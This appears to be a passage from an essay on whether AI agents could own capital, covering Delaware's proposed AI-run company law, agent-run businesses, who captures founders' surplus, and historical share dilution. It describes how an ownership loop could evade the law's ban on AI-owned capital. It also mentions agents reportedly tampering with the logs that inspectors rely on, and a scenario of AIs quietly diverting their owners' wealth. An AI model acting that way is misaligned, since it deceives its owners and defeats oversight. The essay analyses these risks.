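An AIC could get around the ban quite easily by using an intermediate company. Suppose an AIC called Alpha forms an ordinary Delaware LLC called Middle, and Middle becomes the member of a second AIC, Beta. Middle is allowed to be Beta's member because it is an LLC, and the draft does not require anyone to check who owns Middle. Alpha's stated purpose would have to cover the investment, but a business purpose can be broad.

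This chain would not create any AI-owned capital. Beta's profits would go to Middle, then to Alpha, and then to Alpha's member. If that member is a person, or a company that people own, the whole chain counts as human wealth.

A loop of ownership would be more serious. Suppose a person owns Middle, which is the member of Alpha, and then transfers Middle to Alpha. Alpha and Middle now own each other. This is Bayern's pair of LLCs with an AIC in place of one of them. Every company has an owner and no AIC is a member of another AIC, but no person is entitled to the profits. If the agent could spend the money as it liked, the capital would be AI-owned.

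The trial would make such a loop hard to maintain. The member must be a Delaware entity approved by a state committee. It has to report regularly, open its records to inspection and be technically able to shut its agent down. Officials could dissolve an AIC that went beyond its approved plan or acted against public policy, and they would have good grounds to act if they learned of a loop.

The public would be less likely to find out. An AIC's public founding certificate names the member, but if the member is an LLC, the certificate does not have to name the people behind it. Most of what the member sends to the trial's supervisors would be exempt from public-records requests. If Delaware later made the AIC permanent and kept the ownership wording but dropped the trial's checks, the loop would become practical.

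### The capital requirement and the trial

An AIC would have to keep enough capital to pay its debts and to suit its business. Its total assets would have to exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash assets. If the minimum were $1 million and the AIC owed $3 million, it would need assets of more than $4 million, including $1 million in cash. With assets of $6 million, the member could take out almost $2 million. If the assets fell to $3.5 million, the member would have to put in more than $500,000.

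In return, the member would normally not be liable for the AIC's debts. The member could lose that protection by letting the capital fall too low, using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or letting the AIC do business outside its stated purpose. The agent could decide to pay profits to the member, but neither could withdraw money the AIC needed to meet the capital rule.

The trial would run for 30 months after the law took effect, and each test could last up to 24 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Although the company rules allow a human to be a member, only Delaware entities could apply to the trial. The AICs could do business only with other entities, not individual consumers, and they could not be banks.

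### The dispute over Delaware's plan

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) want to give an agent a registered company that people can identify and sue. They expect the activity to move otherwise offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, a legal technology company that leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs.

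Delaware and Norm Ai both have an interest in the plan. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Texas and Nevada have been competing for those companies. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

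Most of the criticism concerns who would pay if an AIC caused harm. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan for handling the damage AI-run companies could do, according to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the aim was to define who is liable, not to remove liability.

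State Representative Frank Burns thinks the liability protection would encourage people to use riskier models. Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on the draft, points to the consumer protections and to the logs that AICs would have to keep. Fasken notes that agents in recent security incidents have reportedly tampered with records, so an AIC's agent might be able to alter the logs that inspectors use to judge it.

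The critics' point about deterrence seems to me stronger than their complaint that nobody needs an AIC.

A human manager who breaks the law risks losing their career and reputation and possibly going to prison, but these threats don't deter software. The capital requirement can replace only part of that deterrent, because an AIC could do far more damage than its capital would cover.

In late October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct. Comer also worried that insiders could use the rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. The committee asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials'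 AI chat logs, by November 9. Meyer noted that the letter had come just before an election and said the state would wait a few days for "the political winds" to die down.

AICs do not exist yet. When Comer wrote, the state's AI commission still had questions about the draft, so the draft had not gone to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it as a bill. Lawmakers return in January 2027, and passing it would require votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

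President Javier Milei promoted a bill in Argentina as creating "non-human corporations", but its "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee operations, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. That requirement does not address who owns the company. The bill was in congressional committees in late September.

### The A-corp

The A-corp, the AI-run but human-owned corporation from *How to Count AIs*, could hold property and make contracts in its own name, as an AIC could. The main difference for tracing wealth is disclosure. Many states let people form an LLC without revealing who owns it, but an A-corp's founders would have to disclose its ownership, and a sale would take effect only once it was entered in a public register, as with real estate. That register would expose a loop like the one between Alpha and Middle if it had to name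 the people at the end of every chain of companies, but it would have the same gap as Delaware's draft if it recorded only the immediate owner.

### Four agents in business

**Truth Terminal** is a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. That October, an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and people sent tokens to the bot's wallet. The price rose, and the holdings were soon worth millions of dollars on paper.

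News reports called Truth Terminal an AI millionaire, but Ayrey controlled the wallet and could turn the bot off. Ayrey has talked about having a non-profit hold the assets for the bot. If the non-profit's rules required its managers to spend the money as the bot wished, the bot would be in something like a beneficiary's position. It would still have no right it could enforce in court, and people would still make the payments.

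Manfred is an AI agent that, by its maker's account, set up its own company in Ohio in May 2026. Even if that is accurate, filing the papers would not make Manfred the owner or directly entitle it to the company's profits, because it is not a legal person. An Ohio company needs a statutory agent to receive legal documents, which must be an Ohio resident or a business with an address in the state. To get a federal tax number, the company must also name a human as its "responsible party". Neither has to own the company, so these requirements don't determine who is entitled to its profits.

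**Andon Market** is a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage. An agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, as Quinn describes, but owns no part of the shop. Andon Labs, the company that set up the shop and paid for it, keeps any profit, bears any loss, and can replace Luna or switch it off.

The journalist Evan Ratliff created the start-up HurumoAI in 2025 and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents, including its chief executive. He described the experiment in the podcast *Shell Game*. The agents helped to build a web app that procrastinates on the user's behalf. They also used up $30 of computing credit discussing a staff outing that nobody had planned. Ratliff paid the bills and could shut the agents down. Two of the agents had the title of co-founder, but this did not give them the legal ability to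 hold shares.

| | Who supplied the money | Who holds title | Who can switch the agent off | What it earned or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Andreessen and token holders | Ayrey, who controlled the wallet | Ayrey | Millions of dollars on paper in 2024, mostly in a volatile token |
| Manfred | Unconfirmed | The Ohio company, whose owner is unconfirmed | Presumably its maker | No confirmed profit |
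| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Any profit or loss goes to Andon Labs |
| HurumoAI | Ratliff | Ratliff, as the human founder | Ratliff | No profit reported in Ratliff's 2025 account |

None of the four is a confirmed case of AI-owned capital, so the best estimate of the total today is zero or very close to it. Counting Truth Terminal's wallet would hardly change this, because even if it held $50 million, that would be about one ten-millionth of the world's roughly $500 trillion in household wealth.

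The estimate could miss agents that hold money in secret. An LLC with anonymous owners looks much the same from outside whether it belongs to a person or to nobody, and a cryptocurrency wallet reveals even less. But a hidden agent would need to control a great deal of money to noticeably change the human share of wealth, and the larger its business grew, the more reason banks, suppliers and tax authorities would have to ask who owned it.

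## Who would capture the value of a firm that an AI agent founds?

If people own an AI agent, they also own the firms it founds, and the leakage rate λ is zero. λ can rise above zero only if some agents can keep what they earn. It then depends on how much of a new firm's value the agent can keep when investors, suppliers and rival agents compete for it. Millidge expects agents always to keep some. The main reason to doubt this is that anyone with the files can copy software, so many agents might be able to found the same firm. Competition would then pass most of the firm's value to its customers and to whoever owns the chips, energy and land it needs.

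### When people own the founder

Suppose a company that people own runs an agent, and the agent spends 10 units of the company's money to build a subsidiary worth 50. The gain of 40 belongs to the company's shareholders. If the company had rented the agent from an AI developer for 15, the shareholders would gain 25 and the developer would receive 15. The fee affects which people get richer, but the human share of wealth stays at 100%.

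Growiec and colleagues treat it as the default that income from AI services goes to AI companies that people own. They list several ways this could end. Managers hoping to gain market share and profits could let an AI control the proceeds. A government could make the AI a legal person. The AI could also act through human "puppets", operate illegally, or take control by force.

An owner who wants profit has no obvious reason to let an agent keep the money. The AI researcher Tom Davidson raises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that people could lose their influence step by step without any AI setting out to seize it. Competition may push owners to give up control of their capital without pushing them to give up the returns. Davidson points out that a person can tell an agent to make as much money as possible,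 never check on it, and still keep all the profit.

Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, because agents that serve their owners are more useful. Independent agents would, in Millidge's view, come from mistakes, from people who build them on purpose, or from owners who grant their agents a little more autonomy each year. Davidson adds that people might let AIs own property out of sympathy.

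So both writers expect λ to start at about zero. They disagree about what would happen once some agents did keep their earnings.

### Why some of the value might leak

If a few agents could keep what they earn and people owned everything else, the agents would have to rent or buy all their equipment from people. Millidge argues that people would still not capture all the new value, even if they acted together as a monopoly.

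**New kinds of capital.** Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories earned more than land and could expand much further, so industrialists who started with far less wealth overtook the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power, AI systems, and things nobody can yet name. People who own today's assets might be slow to notice, or might find it costly to switch.

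This seems the weakest of the reasons. Shares are much easier to sell than an inherited estate, and the new assets have to be built from old ones that people own, such as chip plants and building sites. Investors can still easily back the wrong company. Astral Codex Ten notes that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet revolution failed to enrich Yahoo. But the gains those investors miss usually go to other investors, and they go to AI agents only if the agents hold the new assets first.

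Millidge expects AI founders to know better than human investors what their firms could be worth, and so to raise capital on better terms. The investors would be like a landlord renting a field to an industrialist. In a farming economy, the landlord knew roughly what each field would yield and could set a rent that took almost everything the tenant produced beyond a bare living. An industrialist knew much better than the landlord what the same field was worth as a factory site, and so could rent it for less than its full value.

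People will have AI advisers, which should close part of the information gap between them and AI founders. An adviser can study the market as well as the founder can, though it may not know the founder's plans. Knowing more than investors also doesn't always help a founder. Investors who can't tell good founders from bad ones offer all of them mediocre terms, and a good founder who needs the money has to accept. An investor might also ask to test a copy of an AI founder before investing, which nobody can do with a human founder.

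**One price for many founders.** Say three agents each want to rent a slot in a data centre for a year. Their projects are worth 20, 32 and 40 after all other costs, but the owner doesn't know which agent has which project. If the owner could charge each agent the full value of its project, the rent would total 92 and the agents would keep nothing. If the owner has to charge everybody the same price, the best price is 32. Two agents pay it, so the owner receives 64, and the agent with the best project keeps 8, which is 11% of the 72 that the two projects are worth.

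Perfect price discrimination means charging each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Millidge argues that zero leakage would require it, and that nobody can achieve it in a fast-changing economy, where even the founders don't know what their projects will be worth.

The owner could auction the slot. If two agents can each carry out the project worth 40, each will bid up to 40, and the owner gets the full value without knowing anything about the project. If only one agent can do it, and the next-best use of the slot is worth 32, the winner pays about 32 and keeps 8. An agent's gain is then the difference between the value it can create with an asset and the value the next-best bidder can create.

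The auction raises the rent only if slots are scarce. If the data centre had five slots for the three agents, and each slot cost 5 to run, the rent would fall towards 5. The agents would keep 77 of the 92, unless they also had to compete for customers. Millidge similarly argues that landowners competed with each other and so could charge industrialists only the market rent.

A founder who needs no outside money doesn't have to share the firm with anyone. Millidge observes that successful websites and apps created enormous value from tiny investments, which left their founders with unusually large stakes. A company with AI staff might need even less investment, since it could start with a rented server and pay for its growth out of sales.

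Outside investors have no way to capture any of that value, which makes this the most convincing of Millidge's reasons. But an agent that rents computing power by the hour pays the server's supplier from the first day, and if computing power is short, most of the firm's earnings could go to rent. The agent's share of the value again depends on how many others could do the same work and how scarce its inputs are.

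### Copies of the founder

Millidge attributes the industrialists' success partly to their rarity. Very few people knew how to run a factory, while many landowners had sites to let, so landowners had to compete for tenants. Millidge sees the same pattern in start-ups, where investors outnumber founders with the right skills.

Software could reverse this, because once one agent can found a successful company, its developer can run thousands of copies for the cost of the computing. Davidson expects that even if AIs earn wages, competition could push those wages down to subsistence, because companies can quickly make more chips to run more AIs. For an agent, subsistence means the cost of its electricity and hardware. An agent that earns only this has nothing left to save or invest, so λ is close to zero.

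But copies compete only if they have different goals. A thousand copies of one agent that share a goal and a bank account have no reason to bid against each other and would act more like a single large company. An independent agent might also refuse to let anyone copy it. Competition would then have to come from agents with other developers or other goals, and there may be few of those among the most capable agents. According to Growiec and colleagues, a handful of companies dominate the market for frontier AI because training the best models costs so much and each one can spread quickly to available hardware.

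Copying the founder also doesn't copy any patents, loyal customers, or data from two years of trading that the firm may have. Gârleanu and Panageas build their model around this kind of advantage, with each blueprint earning a profit that competitors can't fully take away. In the version they fit to data, these profits make up 16% of output and workers receive the other 84%. If AI agents replaced those workers, competition among copies might hold down the price of the work, but an agent that owned a valuable blueprint could still profit from it.

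Competition among AI founders would therefore probably prevent large gains from skill alone, but it would be much less likely to prevent gains from owning something that rivals can't reproduce.

### Chips, energy and land

If competition among agents drives down their earnings, part of the value goes to customers through lower prices. The rest goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do all essential mental work, the scarce resource will be physical capital, including the chips and robots that AI needs to act. In the long run, physical capital's share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software both approach zero.

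Their example of how this works is a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ).

Y is output, K is physical capital, and S is the mental work, done by people or AIs, that directs it. The parameter α sets the weight on physical capital, and θ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Growiec and colleagues make θ negative, which means that each input is of little use without enough of the other, as with robots and the instructions they follow.

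Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is −1, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. With 100 units of each input, output is 100 and each input earns half of it. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the supply of mental work while physical capital stays at 100.

| Mental work | Output | Income of physical capital | Income of mental work | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
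| 1,000 | 182 | 165 | 17 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 196 | 2 | 99% |

A hundredfold increase in mental work less than doubles output, and total income from mental work falls from 50 to 2. The machines' owners get almost all the income. Since people own the machines at the start, this helps the human share, although most people own very little of the machinery.

The share rises towards 100% only while mental work grows faster than physical capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the two to grow at the same rate in the long run, but the formula would then hold the split steady, which doesn't fit easily with a share that approaches 100%. Their result seems more reliable while software improves faster than anyone can build chips and robots. They also leave monopoly profits unspecified, so the formula can't show how much an agent would earn from a patent or loyal customers.

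Growiec and colleagues think AI software's share of income may soar temporarily in the early years, before the supply of chips and robots begins to limit output. The more of today's equipment AI can operate, the larger this gain would be. An agent that kept its earnings from those years could buy data centres and land, and would then own some of the physical capital that later limits output.

Not every asset connected with chips will stay scarce, either. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers Nvidia a good investment for the early stages of an AI boom, but notes that its business is intellectual work, which a superintelligent AI could replace. Investors would at some point want to move into physical capital. In the formula, a chip design counts as mental work and a chip factory as physical capital.

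Even chip factories are scarce only until somebody builds more. While chips are in short supply, the owners of existing factories earn unusually high profits, which encourage others, possibly including AI agents, to build new ones. The supply of land is harder to increase, but Gârleanu and Panageas warn that land protects its owners from displacement only if any firm can use it. If a site suits only a particular group of firms, it loses value along with those firms when newcomers displace them.

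### Buying into firms while they are young

People could also try to own the new firms. Gârleanu and Panageas divide new blueprints into those that arise inside existing companies, those in new firms that sell shares to investment funds, and those in new firms without such backers. Existing investors automatically own the blueprints inside existing companies, can buy up to a set fraction of the fund-backed firms, and get nothing from the rest.

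Suppose an economy has 100 old blueprints and 20 new ones. Ten of the new ones arise in existing companies, six in fund-backed firms whose founders sell 80% of the shares, and four in firms with no outside investors. Existing investors then own 114.8 of the 120 blueprints (100 + 10 + 4.8), or about 96%. Without the funds, they would own 110, or about 92%. If existing companies had produced all 20 new blueprints, existing investors would own 100%.

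In this example, human wealth is protected mostly by innovation happening inside companies that humans already own, and access to start-ups adds only a little. Large companies today often lose to start-ups because they are slow and their best people leave. A company that could freely copy its best agents might not have this problem. If human-owned companies founded most new businesses as subsidiaries, an ordinary index fund would own part of them from the start.

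If independent start-ups do most of the founding instead, index funds will miss their early years. Millidge notes that a few venture capital funds and start-up programmes such as Y Combinator come close to covering Silicon Valley's start-ups, but outsiders find it hard to invest in them. Most people's best chance of owning a share is through a pension fund that invests in a venture fund, and managers take fees at each step.

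Pension funds get very uneven results from this kind of investment. Gârleanu and Panageas compared the average yearly returns of US public pension plans from 2003 to 2018. Returns ranged from 4.7% to 7.3% on listed shares, and from 0% to 13.5% on private equity and other alternative investments. The model reproduces this spread by giving each fund access to only half of the new fund-backed firms, so a plan can easily miss the few that become very valuable.

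US regulators add a further barrier by restricting who may invest in private companies, so wealthy people are generally the only individuals who can, according to a question-and-answer summary of the paper *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*. In that paper, Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026) report that wealthy Americans' share of early-stage funding tripled between 2004 and 2022. They estimate that the extra returns on these investments explain 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5% from 2010 to 2022. Because wealthy people's money was available, start-ups were also 5.6% more likely to stay private, which kept them out of index funds for longer.

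These gains moved wealth from some people to others, so the human share did not change. The same rules would matter more if AI agents founded the firms. A small number of wealthy people would then be the only humans who could buy in early, and a founder with few possible investors may turn to other agents for money.

Existing shareholders sometimes have a right to buy new shares before outsiders can, known as a pre-emptive right. UK company law gives shareholders this right when a company sells new shares for cash, unless they vote to waive it. In Delaware, they have it only if the company's charter grants it. In the earlier example of a firm that sold 25 new shares to an agent at half price, existing owners with this right could buy those shares themselves, and no value would pass to the agent. But the UK right doesn't cover shares that staff receive as pay, and no pre-emptive right gives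 anyone a claim on a separate firm that an agent founds.

### Why founders keep a stake

Even investors with full access can rarely buy a whole start-up. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in 1994 that this is because founders can sell shares but not a binding promise to keep working. Suppose a firm is worth 50 with its founder and 15 without. Whatever the contract says, the founder can threaten to leave unless the investors accept a smaller share, and a founder who bargains hard enough can push them down to 15. Investors who foresee this won't put in more than 15.

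Suppose the founder is an AI agent and the investors have the right to run a copy of it. If the firm would be worth 45 with the copy in charge, the agent can gain at most 5 by threatening to leave. If the agent holds the only copy of itself, it can make the same threat as a human founder.

Gârleanu and Panageas instead emphasise the founder's motivation to work hard. In a typical first round of venture funding, founders keep 20–30% of the shares, the venture fund gets 30–40%, and the rest goes to earlier backers and a reserve for staff. In the model, founders keep about 20%, to allow for shares they give up in later rounds. A developer might be able to train an agent to work hard without any shares, but an agent with goals of its own might respond to ownership much as a person does.

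Selling more of the firm at a fair price would not reduce λ, since the agent would get the same value in cash. The investors need a reason for the agent to accept less, such as a rival agent ready to do the same work or a contract, signed before the agent founded the firm, that entitles them to it.

### AI systems that invest for people

People might not have to find the best start-ups themselves. Davidson argues that superhuman AI could invest on their behalf and earn them a large income, as long as it did not sabotage them. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that it would be hard to index an economy during a technological upheaval, and cited Millidge's essay. Davidson answered that the AIs would go well beyond buying index funds and would pick investments for people, as venture capitalists do for their clients now. In Davidson's view, this would fail only if the AIs were quite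 badly misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their owners did not share.

Another participant in the discussion objected that good advice doesn't help people who aren't allowed to act on it. At the time, most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

A third participant replied that these rules restrict AIs at least as much as people. It should be easier for a person to qualify as an investor than for an agent, so the rules give agents no advantage over people who have AI help. The objector granted that the law would shut out most AIs too, but said that a few AIs might run inside the most successful new companies and could copy themselves quickly to exploit their position. The third participant still didn't see why these AIs would outgrow people who had the same access and AI help.

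The last reply seems right about investing, but it doesn't settle who gets the value when an agent founds a firm. If the agent can own property, it doesn't need permission to invest in its own firm. The legal barrier applies to outsiders, who in this case would be people. Agents generally can't own anything today, and where that is so, the third participant's argument is much stronger. The investment rules would then concentrate wealth among the people who qualify, as the third participant also expected.

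Davidson also describes how AI investors could cause leakage. In this scenario, AIs don't try to seize power, but they care about different things than their owners do, and anyone who wants to compete has to use them. Each AI gives its owner a tiny amount of value and diverts more than 99% to its own purposes. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but not very likely, partly because millions of AI researchers could be working on alignment in the meantime. If it happened, official records might list people as the owners of nearly everything even though λ was close to 100%.

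A reader of Millidge's essay argued the opposite, that people would probably keep most of the world's capital, even without a ban on independent agents, if they had AI that was reliably loyal and as capable as any other. The reader imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of all industrialists and workers were completely devoted to making them richer. The aristocrats would have known as much as anyone about factories and would have owned their share of the new ones.

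Suppose 95 of every 100 agents that can found firms work for people, and 5 work for themselves. If they are all equally good at founding firms, people receive about 95% of the founder's surplus. If that surplus is a quarter of the growth on human-held capital, λ is 5% of a quarter, or 1.25%. Now suppose the agents that work for people lose a fifth of their opportunities because they have to wait for a person's approval. The independent agents' share of the surplus rises from 5% to about 6%, and λ rises to about 1.5%. At this stage, the number of independent agents matters much more than a moderate handicap on the loyal ones.

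As the reader stated, the reply depends on loyal AI being competitive and on nobody using violence. Millidge's proposal to keep a human "in the loop" would make it harder for loyal AI to be competitive, though it would also help prevent independent agents from appearing.

### The forecast that ownership will freeze

The No Set Gauge essay that Alexander answers predicts the opposite, that the division of wealth will stop changing. Today a person with no savings can get rich by starting a successful business. According to the essay, this will end once AI does it better than any person, and a family that owns a thousandth of the world's wealth will keep owning a thousandth.

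The years just before this point could be very unequal. Shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else and create a class of trillionaires who, with their descendants, would stay on top. Governments might also redistribute less. On this account, democracies look after their citizens partly because a strong economy needs an educated and fairly free workforce, and AI would remove that need.

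Alexander raises many doubts. Voters who reject wealth taxes now might accept them if the alternative were permanent rule by unemployed billionaires, and taxes high enough to keep the return on wealth below economic growth would eventually make people equal. Alexander considers this quite likely. Rich people could also divide their fortunes among many children, though some would not.

Differences in saving could also break the freeze. Alexander imagines that investments grow a thousandfold in a year and that everybody receives a basic income of $50,000. Somebody who invests half of it has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a neighbour who spends everything has only the next payment, even though both had access to the same return.

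Equal returns are a strong assumption. Trammell cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest US university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Piketty argues that this is because bigger funds can hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments. Cheap AI advice might remove the advantage in managers, but a small saver would still lack access to many private firms.

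In *dos capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists unstated assumptions that Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing inequality depends on. People have to remain the main owners of capital. They have to control their own decisions and invest sensibly in a world where AI far outmatches them. Everyone has to keep respecting property claims indefinitely, however large those claims become. The first assumption presupposes that leakage to AI agents will be small, so a forecast that relies on it can't be evidence for that.

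In a later essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), Alexander considers it unlikely that a few oligarchs will permanently own everything, because that future is a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and abundance for all. There is little in the essay about how people and AI agents would divide the wealth in an abundant world.

### Where the two forecasts part

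Millidge and No Set Gauge both expect AI to run the economy, and both forecasts need property rights to survive. They differ on these assumptions:

| | Ownership freezes | Ownership leaks to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled to a firm that an agent founds | The people who own the agent | The agent, in at least some cases |
| Who owns new firms at the start | Existing owners, in proportion to their wealth | Mostly the founders |
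| How well AI serves human investors | As well as it serves anyone | Less well, because founders know more |
| Who gets the founder's surplus | Existing owners | Agents keep part of it |
| What returns people earn | Nearly equal for everyone | Higher for those who hold new kinds of capital |

The assumption about who is entitled to the firm matters most. If an agent's owners are entitled to everything it founds, the other differences only move wealth from some people to others. If agents can keep the firms, the human share can stay high only if loyal agents do most of the founding or competition leaves independent agents earning little more than their running costs.

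## How fast did new capital dilute old owners in the past?

No AI agent is known to own a company, so all the evidence on dilution comes from human owners displacing other human owners. In countries that escaped heavy war damage, the dividends on an existing share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy over the twentieth century. Shareholders lost less than this gap because they could reinvest the dividends they received. Large fortunes also changed hands quickly, but new firms caused only part of that turnover.

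### The 2% estimate

Bernstein and Arnott (2003) argued in *Earnings Growth* that profits per share could not grow faster than the economy for long, although many investors in the 1990s had expected them to. Apart from the Great Depression, US companies' total profits had stayed at about 8–10% of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's yearly output, since 1929, so they grew about as fast as the economy. But the profit on each existing share grew more slowly, because new companies listed their shares and old ones issued more.

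They measured the gap in two ways. First, they compared the growth of share prices with the growth of the economy. US share prices had risen by 2.48% a year after inflation since 1871, while GDP had grown by 3.45%, a gap of about 1 percentage point. Nearly half of the price rise came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit, which can't continue forever. Without that increase, the gap would have been about 2 points.

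Bernstein and Arnott then compared dividends per share with GDP in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. The figures in this table are yearly averages after inflation, and the total return includes reinvested dividends.

| | Growth of dividends per share | GDP growth | Gap | Total return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries without heavy war damage | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.3 points | 6.4% |
| Nine countries with heavy war damage | −1.4% | 2.7% | 4.1 points | 4.0% |
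| All 16 | −0.5% | 2.8% | 3.3 points | 5.1% |
| United States | 0.6% | 3.3% | 2.7 points | 6.7% |
| United Kingdom | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.5 points | 5.8% |

The gap ranged from 0.2 points in Sweden to 7.5 in Japan. In the war-damaged countries, companies had to raise a lot of new money to replace what the wars had destroyed. These economies recovered, but prewar shareholders owned much less of them. Bernstein and Arnott conjecture that very fast technological change could have a similar effect, because it makes equipment worthless "as surely as bombs and bullets". Several of the nine countries also went through political upheaval and confiscation, so the group's 4.1-point gap is a poor guide to what technology alone would do.

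The other method counts shares. If the total value of a stock market rises tenfold while the average share price rises fivefold, there must be twice as many shares as before. In general,

net dilution = (1 + c) / (1 + r) − 1,

where c is the growth in the market's total value and r is the growth in its price index. A change in how highly investors value shares affects c and r equally, so it drops out. Bernstein and Arnott applied the formula to a database of US listed shares from the end of 1925 to 2001. Total value had grown 5.49 times as much as prices, which works out at 2.3% more shares every year.

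That equals the gap in the seven countries, but partly by luck. The US gap was 2.7 points, and the gap can widen for reasons unrelated to new shares, such as companies starting to pay out less of their profits.

Gârleanu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing dividends with dividends. From about 1960 to 2010, total US dividends grew about 2% a year faster than dividends per share on the S&P 500 index. They then added back the growth in the index divisor (its notional share count) that came from new companies joining the index. With this correction, the index's dividends kept pace with total dividends, so most of the gap seems to come from new companies.

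A later estimate by Gârleanu and Panageas is close to both. Companies already on the US market at the start of a five-year period account for an average of 89% of its value at the end, so they lose about 2.3% of their share to newcomers each year.

All of these figures describe stock markets, and a company can be decades old when it lists. If a family sells shares in a business it has owned since 1950, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of the market, but nobody's fraction of total wealth has changed.

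### Buybacks

Companies can also buy back and cancel their own shares, so that each remaining share represents a larger fraction of the company. US companies now do this on a huge scale. Brightman (2015), of Research Affiliates, an investment firm that Arnott has chaired, tested whether buybacks had ended dilution.

In 2014, US listed companies spent $696 billion on buybacks. Their cash-flow statements showed only $257 billion of new shares, but these statements leave out most of the shares that companies use to pay for takeovers. Brightman used market values instead and counted about $1.2 trillion of new shares. This overstates the addition to the market because it includes shares that replaced others already listed. For example, the pipeline company Kinder Morgan issued $118.5 billion of stock while it retired the shares of several subsidiaries. The share-counting formula excludes such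 swaps, and by that measure net dilution was 1.8% in 2014. The average for 1935 to 2014 was 1.7%, so record buybacks had not visibly reduced dilution.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp that year did add to the market, because WhatsApp was a private company and its owners received new Facebook shares. Facebook's existing shareholders then owned a smaller fraction of a company that also included WhatsApp.

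*Every Share Counts* (2025), by the stock index compiler MSCI, tracked index divisors in many countries from June 2002 to May 2025. The divisors fell in the US, Ireland and the Netherlands, which suggests that buybacks exceeded new shares. They rose most in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and China, where companies raised new money to expand. Japan and Europe as a whole had moderate dilution.

The US results don't necessarily conflict. Brightman measured the whole listed market, while an index that covers only part of it can lose notional shares when a company drops out. Bernstein and Arnott had warned that the formula works only for indices that include every company.

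Newcomers can gain part of the market even when the share count falls. Suppose a market is worth 1,000, its companies spend 30 on buybacks, and a new company worth 20 lists. The market is now worth 990, so the divisor has fallen by 1%. The newcomer's owners still hold about 2% of the market, as they would have without the buybacks, and the old shareholders have taken 30 of their wealth out as cash. The human share of wealth therefore depends more on the value that newcomers bring in and keep than on the net number of shares.

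### Why shareholders lost less than 2% a year

Much of the new stock made no one poorer. As MSCI notes, new shares hurt existing owners only if the money raised earns too little.

Owners can also maintain their share of the market by reinvesting dividends. Suppose a family owns $10 million of shares, or 1% of a market worth $1 billion. In a year, the shares pay a 4% dividend, or $400,000, and their price rises 3%. New shares add another 2% to the market.

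At the end of the year, the family's shares are worth $10.3 million and the market is worth about $1,050.6 million. If the family spends the whole dividend, it owns 0.98% of the market. To own 1% again, it has to buy about $206,000 of the new shares, which leaves $194,000 to spend. So with a dividend yield of 4% and dilution of 2%, an owner has to reinvest about half of the dividends to keep the same share of the market.

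If the family spent every dividend for 50 years, its fraction of the market would fall from 1% to 0.37%, but its shares would be worth about $44 million, more than four times their starting value. Part of the fall comes from the family's choice to spend its dividends while other people saved theirs. Only the part caused by the founder's surplus is dilution in the strict sense.

Lower dividends leave owners less to spend if they want to keep a constant fraction of the market. At the end of 2014, the S&P 500 yielded 1.9% and US dilution was 1.8%, so an owner would have had to reinvest nearly the whole dividend. Brightman considers subtracting dilution from the yield but doesn't recommend it. That seems right, because a shareholder who spends the dividend has still received it, even if their fraction of the market then falls.

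Over the twentieth century, returns were high enough for owners to keep pace with the economy fairly easily. In the seven countries without heavy war damage, shares returned 6.4% a year while GDP grew by 3.0%. An owner who paid no taxes or fees could have spent about 3.3% of the portfolio every year without falling behind. In the UK, the owner could have spent about 3.8%.

Population growth also explains part of the gap between dividend growth and GDP growth, because a country with more workers needs more workplaces, and someone has to pay for them. In the same seven countries, dividends per share grew 2.3 percentage points more slowly than GDP but only 1.1 points more slowly than GDP per person.

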